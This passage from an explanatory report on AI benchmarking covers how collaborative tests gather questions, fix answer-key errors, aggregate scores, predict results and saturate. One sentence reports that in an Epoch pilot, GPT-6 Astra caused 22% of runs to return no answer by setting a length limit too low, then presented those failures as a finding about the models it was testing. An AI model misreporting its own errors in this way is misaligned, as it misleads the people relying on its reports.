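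Stump and colleagues tried to make sure models failed for the right reasons. Their guidelines excluded guessable answers, questions that were mainly long computations, and failures caused by a trivial misunderstanding, such as reading a variable called π as the number. Solutions could not depend on unpublished work, which frustrated many contributors who wanted to write about their current research. After a question passed the filter, its author had to write a full solution, and in several cases this exposed a mistake. All contributors could then see one another's questions and answers.

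Errors still got through. An AI review after the workshop flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revised questions and 3 removals. Authors later corrected four more answers, three of which then matched GPT-5.5 Pro's earlier answers. The organizers also asked authors to recheck any question that no model had solved, which is a sensible priority because those questions are the most likely to have wrong answer keys.

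A filter also measures difficulty only under its own test conditions. The five models worked without web search or code execution, because earlier runs with these tools had led to brute-force calculations that ran out of time. By September, newer models handled the tools much better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone, and 90 when it could also run code and used a somewhat higher effort setting. The best score on a single attempt rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, and models had solved all but one of the questions at some stage. Part of that rise comes from the tools, and part may come from the questions having been public since June.

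Mistakes are common in very difficult tests even without an open contest. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Stump and colleagues, the update revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. FutureHouse's explanation that the incentives caused the errors in Humanity's Last Exam is therefore at best partial. Difficult questions are also hard for the people who write them, and few people are qualified to notice a mistake.

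A third way to recruit contributors is a task bounty, a set payment for every task that meets a published specification. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has used bounties to collect tasks. Bounties suit agent tasks, which can take days to build, because contributors know what they will earn for acceptable work, whereas most entrants in a prize contest earn nothing. But people who are paid per task have little reason to do more than the specification requires, and may produce many variations on one idea. The organizer can reduce this problem by paying less for similar tasks, or by paying only after someone else has completed the task with the same result.

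### Who answers the call

The nearly 1,000 contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, but they were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The call for questions strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years in a technical industry job or to be doctoral students or above. It also warned that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. The exam therefore measures little of what makes a good nurse or electrician, and many of those skills would be difficult to test with short written answers.

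The questions also had to be in English. Some are about other languages, such as one on syllables in Biblical Hebrew, but a model could do well on all the questions and still be bad at explaining chemistry in Bengali.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, followed by biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%), humanities and social science (9% together), chemistry (7%) and engineering (4%). Other fields make up the remaining 9%. The rules favor mathematics because a very hard mathematical problem can have a single number as its answer, which is rarely true of the hardest questions in sociology. The organizers also wanted this emphasis because they considered advanced mathematics a good test of reasoning that applies in many fields.

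Whatever the cause, the mix of subjects affects the overall score. A model that improves by 20 points in mathematics and nowhere else gains about 8 points on the exam. The same improvement in humanities and social science adds less than 2 points, and in engineering less than 1.

Invitations can have a similar effect within a single field. The Leipzig organizers had the idea for their workshop at a combinatorics meeting, and they led the invitations. Of the 100 questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics, but only three involve analysis and one involves probability theory, though both are major areas of mathematics. The benchmark's full title accurately describes it as a collection of questions in research-level mathematics, but the collection is not representative of the field.

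### What the incentives bought

Despite these problems, the incentives behind Humanity's Last Exam produced a set of questions that a small team could hardly have written. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Another asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. The open call let specialists in such subjects come forward themselves, whereas a team hiring them would have had to know that each subject existed and then find someone who knew it well.

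It was also quick. The call set a deadline of 1 November 2024, less than two months after it went out, and the first version of the paper appeared in January 2025. Speed matters because models improve so fast that a test can be out of date before it is finished. At the time, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, which left little room to tell them apart. Within a year, GPT-4o had scored 2.7% on the new exam and GPT-5 had scored 25.3%. The filter exaggerates that gap but probably doesn't account for most of it.

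The organizers could have kept these advantages and still paid for more checking. With half of the prize pool, they could have paid second specialists $100 per question to solve the 2,500 published questions without seeing the official answers. For the hardest questions $100 would not have been enough, and for some of them a second specialist may not exist. But if the organizers had started with questions where every model gave the same "wrong" answer, they would probably have found many of the incorrect official answers before release.

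## Combining many task scores into one number

To turn thousands of answers into one number, a benchmark's organizers score each item, decide whether to correct for lucky guesses, give each task a weight and average the results. Reasonable people can disagree about each of these choices, and the choices can change which model comes first.

### Scoring an item

Most items earn one point or nothing, but organizers decide how much a model must get right to earn the point. In a sarcasm task from BIG-bench Extra Hard, each item contains three Reddit exchanges, and the model must judge whether each is sarcastic. Random guessing scores 12.5%, or ½ × ½ × ½, so a model evidently needs all three judgments right. The best score that Kazemi and colleagues report is GPT-4o's 38.5%. If its mistakes were independent, GPT-4o judged about 73% of the exchanges correctly, since 0.73 cubed is about 0.39. That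 would be its score if each exchange earned its own point, although guessing would then score 50%.

Organizers also have to decide how to score a response with no usable answer. They usually mark it wrong, which can push a model below the score for random guessing. DeepSeek R1 solved 8% of the logic-grid puzzles in BIG-bench Extra Hard, where guessing would have solved about 15%. Kazemi and colleagues traced most of these below-chance scores to responses that ran on and broke down before reaching an answer, so the 8% probably reflects trouble with long responses as well as with logic.

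### Correcting for chance

The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options per question, chance is 25%, so a score of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%, after correcting for chance. The formula comes from assuming that a model either reliably answers a question correctly or picks an option at random. A model that reliably answers 40 out of 100 questions and picks at random on the other 60 will get about 15 of those right, for a total of about 55.

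Real models often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but never knows the answer would score 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%. The corrected score is still a better guide than the raw score when tasks have different formats. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54% on the causal reasoning task in BIG-bench Extra Hard and 55% on a task about finding errors in bracket sequences. Chance is 38% on the causal task and 1.4% on the bracket task, so the corrected scores are 26% and 54%.

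Correcting for chance can change the order of models in an average over several tasks, though it never does so on a single task. Suppose one model scores 80% on a true-or-false task and 50% on a task with open answers, while another scores 70% and 62%. The second model is ahead on the raw average, 66% to 65%. The correction turns the true-or-false scores into 60% and 40%, which puts the first model ahead, 55% to 51%. Each raw point on the true-or-false task now counts double, because the correction stretches the range from 50% to 100% into one from 0% to 100%.

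### Weights that nobody chose

Organizers can average over all questions, so that every question counts equally, or score each task separately and average the task scores. Humanity's Last Exam averages over questions. Scale Labs, for example, evaluates each model on all the public questions. Each subject therefore counts in proportion to how many of its questions survived review, and mathematics makes up 41% of the score.

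Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how the exam weights its subjects, a choice that has nothing to do with either model. With the exam's actual mix of questions, a model that scores 60% in mathematics and 30% in everything else would beat one that scores 40% throughout, 42% to 40%. If the exam's eight subject groups counted equally, the first model would lose, 34% to 40%. Equal weights are not obviously fairer, since they would make engineering count as much as mathematics just because the organizers gave each its own heading.

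Averaging over tasks still produces accidental weights, because each skill's weight depends on how many tasks contributors submit for it. A BIG-bench contributor who submits addition with two, three, four and five digits as four tasks gives addition four times the weight it would have as one task with four subtasks. Logic puzzles similarly gain weight when twelve teams all submit them, as in the earlier example.

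Tasks with equal weights can also have unequal influence. Among the 12 models in the published results for BIG-bench Extra Hard, scores on the causal reasoning task range from 37% to 54.5%, while scores on an object-counting task range from 0% to 90%. The spread in counting is about five times as wide, so counting has far more effect on which model comes first on an ordinary average. Analysts can rescale the tasks to have the same spread, but this magnifies chance differences on tasks where all the models are about equally good. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models were tested.

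An alternative is to choose the mix deliberately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests for the company's index under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Because the company chose these tests deliberately, critics can challenge its choice.

### How the rule picks the winner

Suppose two models take three tasks. Model A scores 90, 90 and 10, and Model B scores 65, 65 and 55.

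| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner | What the rule is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 63.3 | 61.7 | A | Estimating success when all three kinds of work are equally common |
| Tasks won | 2 | 1 | A | Finding which model is more often the better choice |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 61.3 | B | Finding a model without serious weaknesses |
| Worst task | 10 | 55 | B | Finding how bad things could get |

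The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. If someone needs one success on each task and can keep trying, it equals the number of successes divided by the expected number of attempts. Model A would need about 1.1 attempts at each of the first two tasks and 10 at the third, or 12.2 in all, so its harmonic mean is 3/12.2, or 24.5%. Model B would need only 4.9 attempts in all. If all three steps had to work the first time, as in an automated process, A would succeed 8% of the time and B 23%, assuming the steps are independent. But a user who can send the third kind of task to another model would do better with A.

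BIG-bench ranks models by their average accuracy across tasks (Zhang and Hardt, 2024, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*). BIG-bench Extra Hard mainly uses the harmonic mean. Kazemi and colleagues chose it because they wanted to measure general reasoning, and an ordinary average can overrate a model that excels at a few tasks but fails at others. The best model, o3-mini, answered 54.2% of the questions correctly, but its harmonic mean was 44.8%.

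The choice also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek R1 averaged about 35% over the 23 tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 24%, yet Flash had the higher harmonic mean, 9.8% to 6.8%. R1 scored zero on two tasks, and because a harmonic mean cannot be calculated with zeros, Kazemi and colleagues first added 1 to every score. R1's two zeros then accounted for about 60% of the sum in the denominator. If R1 had scored 5% on each of those tasks, its harmonic mean would have doubled to 13.5%, while its ordinary average would have risen by less than half a point.

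Penalizing a model for weak spots is reasonable. But if Kazemi and colleagues had added 10 to every score instead of 1, R1 would have beaten Flash, 27.2 to 25.4. The ranking of models' reasoning shouldn't depend on a constant added only to avoid dividing by zero. They switched to an average over questions for a smaller version of the benchmark with 20 questions per task, which is sensible because a weak model can easily get all 20 wrong by bad luck.

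### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Cardinal benchmarks, such as BIG-bench, average the scores. Ordinal benchmarks use only each task's ranking of the models, so a task with a wide spread of scores has no extra influence. HELM, another large collection of language-model tests, is an ordinal benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat the others.

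When a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal rule can meet four reasonable conditions at once. No single task should dictate the overall ranking. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking should too. The order of two models should depend only on how the tasks order those two. And the rule should work for any combination of task rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this result for voting rules around 1950, and Zhang and Hardt restate the proof for benchmarks.

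Rules like HELM's break the condition about pairs of models. In an example from the paper, models C, D and E take nine tasks, and then model F joins them:

| Number of tasks | Order before F joins | Order after F joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C, D, E | C, D, F, E |
| 3 | D, E, C | D, F, E, C |
| 2 | E, C, D | E, C, D, F |

At first, C and D are tied with 10 wins each over other models, and E has 7. Adding F puts D ahead of C by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of C, D and E doesn't change on any task. This happens because F loses to D on all nine tasks but beats C on three. (The paper prints 17 wins for C, but its rankings give 16.)

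The theorem does not apply to cardinal benchmarks, so Zhang and Hardt tested their stability another way. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones pulls every model's score toward chance. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, and so does the task's influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the mix of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. They also measured how much the models' order differed between tasks, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones, and called this diversity.

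The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. Across seven cardinal benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that swapped places and 0.77 with the largest move by any single model. Across eleven ordinal benchmarks, which were disturbed by adding lower-ranked models, the corresponding correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the algorithm could reverse 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models. Even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, one model could move about 45 places. GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the algorithm could reverse only 11% of pairs.

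This result follows partly from near-arithmetic, since changing the tasks' influence can reorder the models only when the tasks rank them differently. The measure of diversity also counts chance disagreement, which is common among 100 models that are all near the top. The algorithm searches for the worst case, so ordinary changes to a benchmark would affect the ranking less. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier calculation that an average of 204 weakly related tasks can be highly reliable, which assumed that the collections of tasks differ only by chance.

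The weights in an open call fall somewhere between chance and the worst case, because they aren't random but nobody picks them to upset the ranking. The variety of tasks in a collaborative benchmark is attractive, but it also makes these weights matter more, and a better averaging rule can't fix that. Publishing the ranking under several sets of weights would help, because readers could see which models stay ahead under all of them.

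### One success or success every time

If models attempt each item several times, testers must also decide how to combine the attempts. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for an item if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and under pass^k, only if all k succeed. When a model has an 80% chance on each independent attempt, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits a system that issues refunds without supervision. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap between the two measures for every AI agent it tested.

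*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict measure to easy questions. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing a question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

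The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% on the lenient measure for families. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. The gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models in the study, so the choice of measure matters most for the weaker models.

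The strict figure is higher than the single-try scores would suggest. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models do so in 85.8% of families, so their mistakes must cluster. They get most families right every time and repeatedly make mistakes on a few, mostly ones that require looking closely at an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates can compound until a model fails most jobs with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail just over half of jobs with 23 independent steps. With clustered errors, it would fail much sooner on some jobs and almost never on others, and a user cannot tell from an average which kind of job they have.

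The 85.8% is also not evidence that the models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least three of four human raters had answered correctly, and Faisal reports that these raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the leading models. A fair comparison on the strict measure would require people to answer all 16 times too. The seed questions also went through a mild adversarial filter, which kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts.

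The team wrote these questions itself, but Google is now asking the public for everyday questions that models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes. If later versions include the winning entries, the exam's weights will also come partly from an open call.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

All these rules assume that the models took the same tasks. Benchmarks become too easy so quickly that models released a few years apart may have no informative test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating a latent scale, meaning one that nobody observes directly but that would account for the observed scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

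score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0% and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken different ones. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula puts its capability one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second is two units harder. If another model has taken only the second benchmark and scored 50%, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. This is two units above the first benchmark's difficulty, so the formula predicts that the model would score 88% on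 the first.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, including BIG-bench Hard. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program started with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so Ho and colleagues set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and people can interpret them only by comparing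 them with gaps between models they know.

The method's strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but useful, and its usefulness is consistent with the strong general factor in the leaderboard data discussed earlier. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability estimates also predicted the length of the tasks each model could complete, measured in human working time. They accounted for 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

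The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. On a four-option test, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If the slope is 1, the formula converts that score to a capability 1.1 units below the test's difficulty. A far weaker model would get the same score and the same estimate. Errors in the answer key cause a similar problem at the top of the range. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on.

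The index also has unintended weights. Splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty makes it count about twice as much, even though the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Developers may also selectively publish results that make their models look good, in which case the missing scores are not missing at random.

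Indices built from different data agree to some extent. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler latent scale to models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. That is good evidence that both can separate weak models from strong ones, but many closely ranked models could still appear in a different order. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, took the sensible precaution of repeating its analysis with two other capability scales, and two of its main results kept the same direction.

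Such an index hides what a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Averaging over many tasks can also hide sudden changes on individual ones, as a later section explains.

Models A and B from the earlier example show how much information the index can lose. If the three tasks had the same difficulty and a slope of 1, the best fit without the penalty would predict each model's ordinary mean on every task. A would rank slightly higher, with a prediction of 63%. That would be 27 points too low on two tasks and 53 points too high on the third, while the predictions for B would be off by at most 7 points. Someone who saw only the index would learn that A is slightly ahead, but not that it fails one of the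 three tasks nine times out of ten.

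## Predicting performance on tasks outside the collection

If BIG-bench scores carry information about other tasks, researchers should be able to use them to predict unseen results. They can test this by hiding some of a model's results, predicting them from the rest and comparing the predictions with the real scores. A successful prediction shows more when the hidden results are less like the visible ones. For a model that has been tested on 100 two-digit additions, another 100 would be new items of a known task, and three-digit subtraction would be a new task of a known kind. Keeping a small company's accounts would be a new kind of task, because it involves finding the receipts, deciding what they were for and noticing when one is missing.

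### New items of a known task

The evidence is strongest for new items. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined methods that compare models using a small set of items selected from a benchmark. It also tested whether these small sets could predict comparisons on new items from the same source, in case they worked only for the original benchmark. They predicted these comparisons almost exactly as well as those on the original items, and only slightly less well when the sets were selected from a single subtask.

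When the tasks stay the same, researchers can sometimes also predict the scores of models that nobody has trained yet. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this curve to their results on each of 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the computation used in training. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. It must have helped that one team trained all the models in much the same way. When Ye and colleagues withheld every BIG-bench result for the largest version of Google's PaLM, their predictor explained only 15% of the variation in its scores.

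The constants A and α differ between benchmarks, so the 12 curves can't be used to predict performance on a thirteenth.

### Hiding parts of BIG-bench

The founding study of that problem for large language models is the one by Ye and colleagues. They gathered 56,143 BIG-bench records covering 51 models from six families and 313 subtasks. Each record gives a model's family and size, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score. The team trained a small neural network on most of the records and used it to predict the others. They measured its success by

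R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)²

which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always giving the average score.

With records hidden at random, R² was 95% and the typical error was 5 points. This flatters the predictor, because near-duplicates of most hidden records were still in the training data. To predict a model's score on a subtask with two worked examples, the network could often use the same model's scores on that subtask with one and three. Ye and colleagues therefore hid larger and larger blocks:

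| What they hid | R², neural network | R², simple rule | Rank correlation within subtasks, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at random | 95% | 71% | 0.61 |
| Everything about one model on one subtask | 93% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Everything about one family on one subtask | 89% | 65% | 0.47 |
| Everything about a group of families on a group of subtasks | 86% | 62% | 0.42 |

For the last row, they divided the model families and the subtasks into three groups each and hid the results for one combination of groups at a time. This imitates the situation of a laboratory that has tested a new model family on two thirds of BIG-bench and wants to predict its results on the rest. The typical error rose to about 8 points.

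The simple rule adds a model effect and a task effect to the overall average, like the first three terms of a score in generalizability theory. It accounts only for some models being better and some tasks being harder, yet it explains 62% of the variation in the hardest test. The network explains about 63% of the remaining variation, which is a substantial improvement, but the simple rule already explains most of the 86% that the network reaches.

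The network was much worse at predicting which model would do better on a given subtask. Its rank correlation was 0.42, which means that, if there are no ties, it put about 71% of pairs of results in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The simple rule's correlation was 0.37, or about 69% of pairs. So for choosing a model for a particular job, the network was hardly better than assuming that the stronger model is stronger everywhere. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to noise, since many BIG-bench tasks were too hard for nearly every model of the time.

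The hidden tasks were not entirely new, either. The network received only a code for each subtask, so it could learn about a hidden one only from other families' results on it. The team also split the data by subtask rather than by task, so four-digit addition could be hidden while five-digit addition was not. Ye and colleagues describe their main tests as interpolation because every family and every subtask appeared somewhere in the training data.

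### What a few tasks reveal about the rest

If scores on some tasks predict scores on others, nobody needs to run every task. Ye and colleagues looked for a "small-bench", a small set of subtasks whose results would let the predictor estimate a new model family's other scores. They tried 5,000 random sets of each size and kept the best. A set of eight predicted the other scores as well as the 24 BIG-bench Hard subtasks in their data did. It included four-digit multiplication, tracking a chess position, forming past tenses and physics. Even 16 subtasks picked at random could match BIG-bench Hard.

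Variety seems to explain much of this. The team also grouped subtasks that the network had learned to treat as similar and took one from each group, which worked about as well as the search. The tasks in BIG-bench Hard vary less in difficulty, because Suzgun's team kept only those that were hard for the models of 2022. It can therefore predict the performance of weak models poorly. Predictions based on it suggested that a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters would beat a small version of GPT-3 on 20% of subtasks and lose on 10%. In the full results, it won on 14% and lost on 30%.

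A large part of BIG-bench is therefore redundant as evidence about the models of 2022, which differed widely in size, but its tasks still test different things. Suppose that eight English and arithmetic tasks had always predicted scores in Persian reading. If a developer then trained a model on an unusual amount of Persian, the prediction would be wrong, and only the Persian test would reveal the error. The choice of the eight tasks is also uncertain because it was based on only six model families. With one of the search methods, adding another task sometimes made the predictions worse.

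### Predicting one benchmark from others

Recent work applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the possible combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, converts the scores to a scale without upper or lower limits and then gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers. In essence, it predicts

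converted score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. When the researchers hid some of the known scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points. That is close to the limit of what such data allow, since running the same benchmark with different software can move a score by more than 5 points.

A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. One of the five was Humanity's Last Exam, so a collaborative benchmark can help predict performance elsewhere even when many of its official answers are wrong. The researchers chose the five using the same table of scores, which may make the error look smaller than it would be on new data. A stricter test on 27 models used only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores, and had a median error of 4.8 points.

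Each of these benchmarks still had scores from at least eight models, so none was entirely new to the predictor. The team began with 316 benchmarks and dropped those with too few results, which are probably also the newest and least conventional. They could check predictions only against published scores, so if developers publish selectively, predictions for the empty cells may be off by more than 4.6 points.

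Predictions can be inaccurate when a benchmark has few known scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a similar test in which one benchmark had only two known scores, and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. This single result raised one prediction method's typical error on that part of the data to 1.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 for the paper's own method.

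Even when a benchmark's scores can be predicted, running it can show where a model fails and whether its training data included the questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not conclude that such benchmarks are unnecessary.

### Benchmarks without any scores

Predicting scores on a new benchmark has to start from a description of it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gathered 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description of the test and how it was run. They removed the dataset names and had other language models predict the scores from the descriptions alone.

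The best predictor, GPT-5, had an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. Its predictions correlated at 0.62 with the real scores, so they account for about 38% of the variation. It had probably not just memorized the answers, because its error was nearly the same for datasets introduced in the paper reporting the result (15.1 points) as for older ones (14.7). Seven doctoral students who tried a sample of 140 predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, only 2 points better than guessing the average.

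The gap between an average error of 14.8 and a median error of 4.6 is large enough to suggest that most of BenchPress's accuracy comes from having other models' scores on the same test. The two measures are not directly comparable, though, and the two studies covered different models. GPT-5 did better at the simpler task of predicting which of two parts of the same dataset GPT-4 or GPT-4o would do worse on.

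Even these benchmarks are mostly of familiar kinds. They have fixed questions and a scoring rule, and their authors publish in the same research literature as other benchmark authors.

### From benchmarks to real work

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI compared six models on work that its own employees do. The 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

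Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Their work met 65% of the scoring requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two that by then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six met the standard for employees.

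Models' rankings seem to have carried over from benchmarks to real work better than their scores did. Fable 5.1 and Astra were both near the top of the index in October, while openly available models, which usually rank lower, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and only about level with it at Epoch's work. Rankings also depend on the kind of benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate indices for the two fields. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

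Epoch's result has its own selection problem. Epoch removed a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that models learn to do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, however much of the original work they can take over. The test also covers only one employer, whose business is studying AI.

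The Remote Labor Index, a broader collection of paid work, gave a similar result in late 2025. It consists of complete projects from freelance websites, and Scale AI reported that the best agent automated only 2.5% of them. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Leading models already scored above 90% on BIG-bench Hard that year. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe what AI can do now, but the contrast shows that high scores on short reasoning problems did not guarantee success on whole projects.

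Hong and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps. Benchmark builders often choose tasks to measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than to match a human standard, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Test conditions can also matter. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in a retail benchmark with real people from four countries. The simulated customers had made agents look too capable on moderately difficult tasks and not capable enough on hard ones.

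### Why an open call cannot test its own limits

Hiding some of the tasks collected through an open call tests whether the remaining tasks predict performance on the hidden ones. It can't test predictions about tasks that the call never attracted or that its rules excluded. In the earlier example, a model scored 60% on machine-gradable computer work but only 50% on computer work as a whole. If an organizer collects 200 machine-gradable tasks and hides 40 of them, the model's average on the other 160 will correctly predict an average near 60% on the hidden ones. Repeating the test with different hidden tasks would only confirm the 60%, without revealing the lower score on computer work as a whole.

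Organizers could make the test harder by hiding all tasks from one contributor or in one subject, instead of choosing tasks at random. This would show whether predictions depend on near-duplicates or on one contributor's habits. The hidden tasks would still have met the same rules about format, difficulty and grading as the rest.

To find out whether a collection predicts performance on new kinds of task, researchers need to get those tasks from another source, such as employers' records of work they have paid for, and test the same models on them and on the benchmark. They would need many more models than Epoch's six. With six models, even an observed correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and quality of work would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98. With 50, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88, though related models would make it wider. Having people judge whole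 projects from 50 models would be expensive.

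## Saturated tasks and leaked questions

A benchmark that ranks models well when it is new may stop doing so within a year. The leading models may have learned to do nearly everything in it (saturation), or they may have seen its questions and answers before the test (contamination). Both produce high scores, and it is often impossible to tell from the scores alone which has happened.

### Why high scores carry less information

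In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same difference in capability produces a smaller gap in scores as models approach 100%. Suppose two models are half a unit apart in capability and the test has a slope of 1. If the weaker model's capability equals the test's difficulty, they score 50% and 62%. If both become three units more capable, they score 95% and 97%, so the gap falls from 12 points to less than 2. Scores also vary less by chance when models answer almost every question correctly, but this variation shrinks much more slowly than the gap. Testers would therefore need about seven times as many questions to separate the two models with the same confidence.

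The generalizability coefficient falls for the same reason. In an invented example, a test has 500 questions. When it is new, models average 50%, their universe scores have a variance of 0.010 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and the error variance for ranking is 0.16 per question. The coefficient is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.16/500), or 0.97. Two years later, the leading models average 95%, their universe scores have a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 1 point), and the error variance is 0.04 per question. The variance between models has fallen by a factor of 100 and the error variance by only a factor of 4, so the coefficient is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.04/500), or 0.56.

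Wrong answer keys make this worse because they stay in the test however good the models become. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and two models get these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 950 sound questions | 935 | 940 |
| Answers that match the 50 wrong keys | 15 | 0 |
| Official score | 95% | 94% |
| Questions actually answered correctly | At most 970 | 990 |

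Model B correctly answered all 50 questions that had wrong answer keys and got no credit for them. Model A got credit for 15 wrong answers, perhaps because it reproduced a misconception held by some of the question writers, or because its training data included the official answers. Model A ranks first even though it made at least three times as many errors. Even with perfect keys, the ranking would be doubtful, because the difference between two such scores on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1 point if the models' mistakes are unrelated.

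A model can't score above 95% on this test through knowledge alone, so a score of 97% would suggest a problem with the test or the model's training rather than greater ability.

### How quickly the scores have risen

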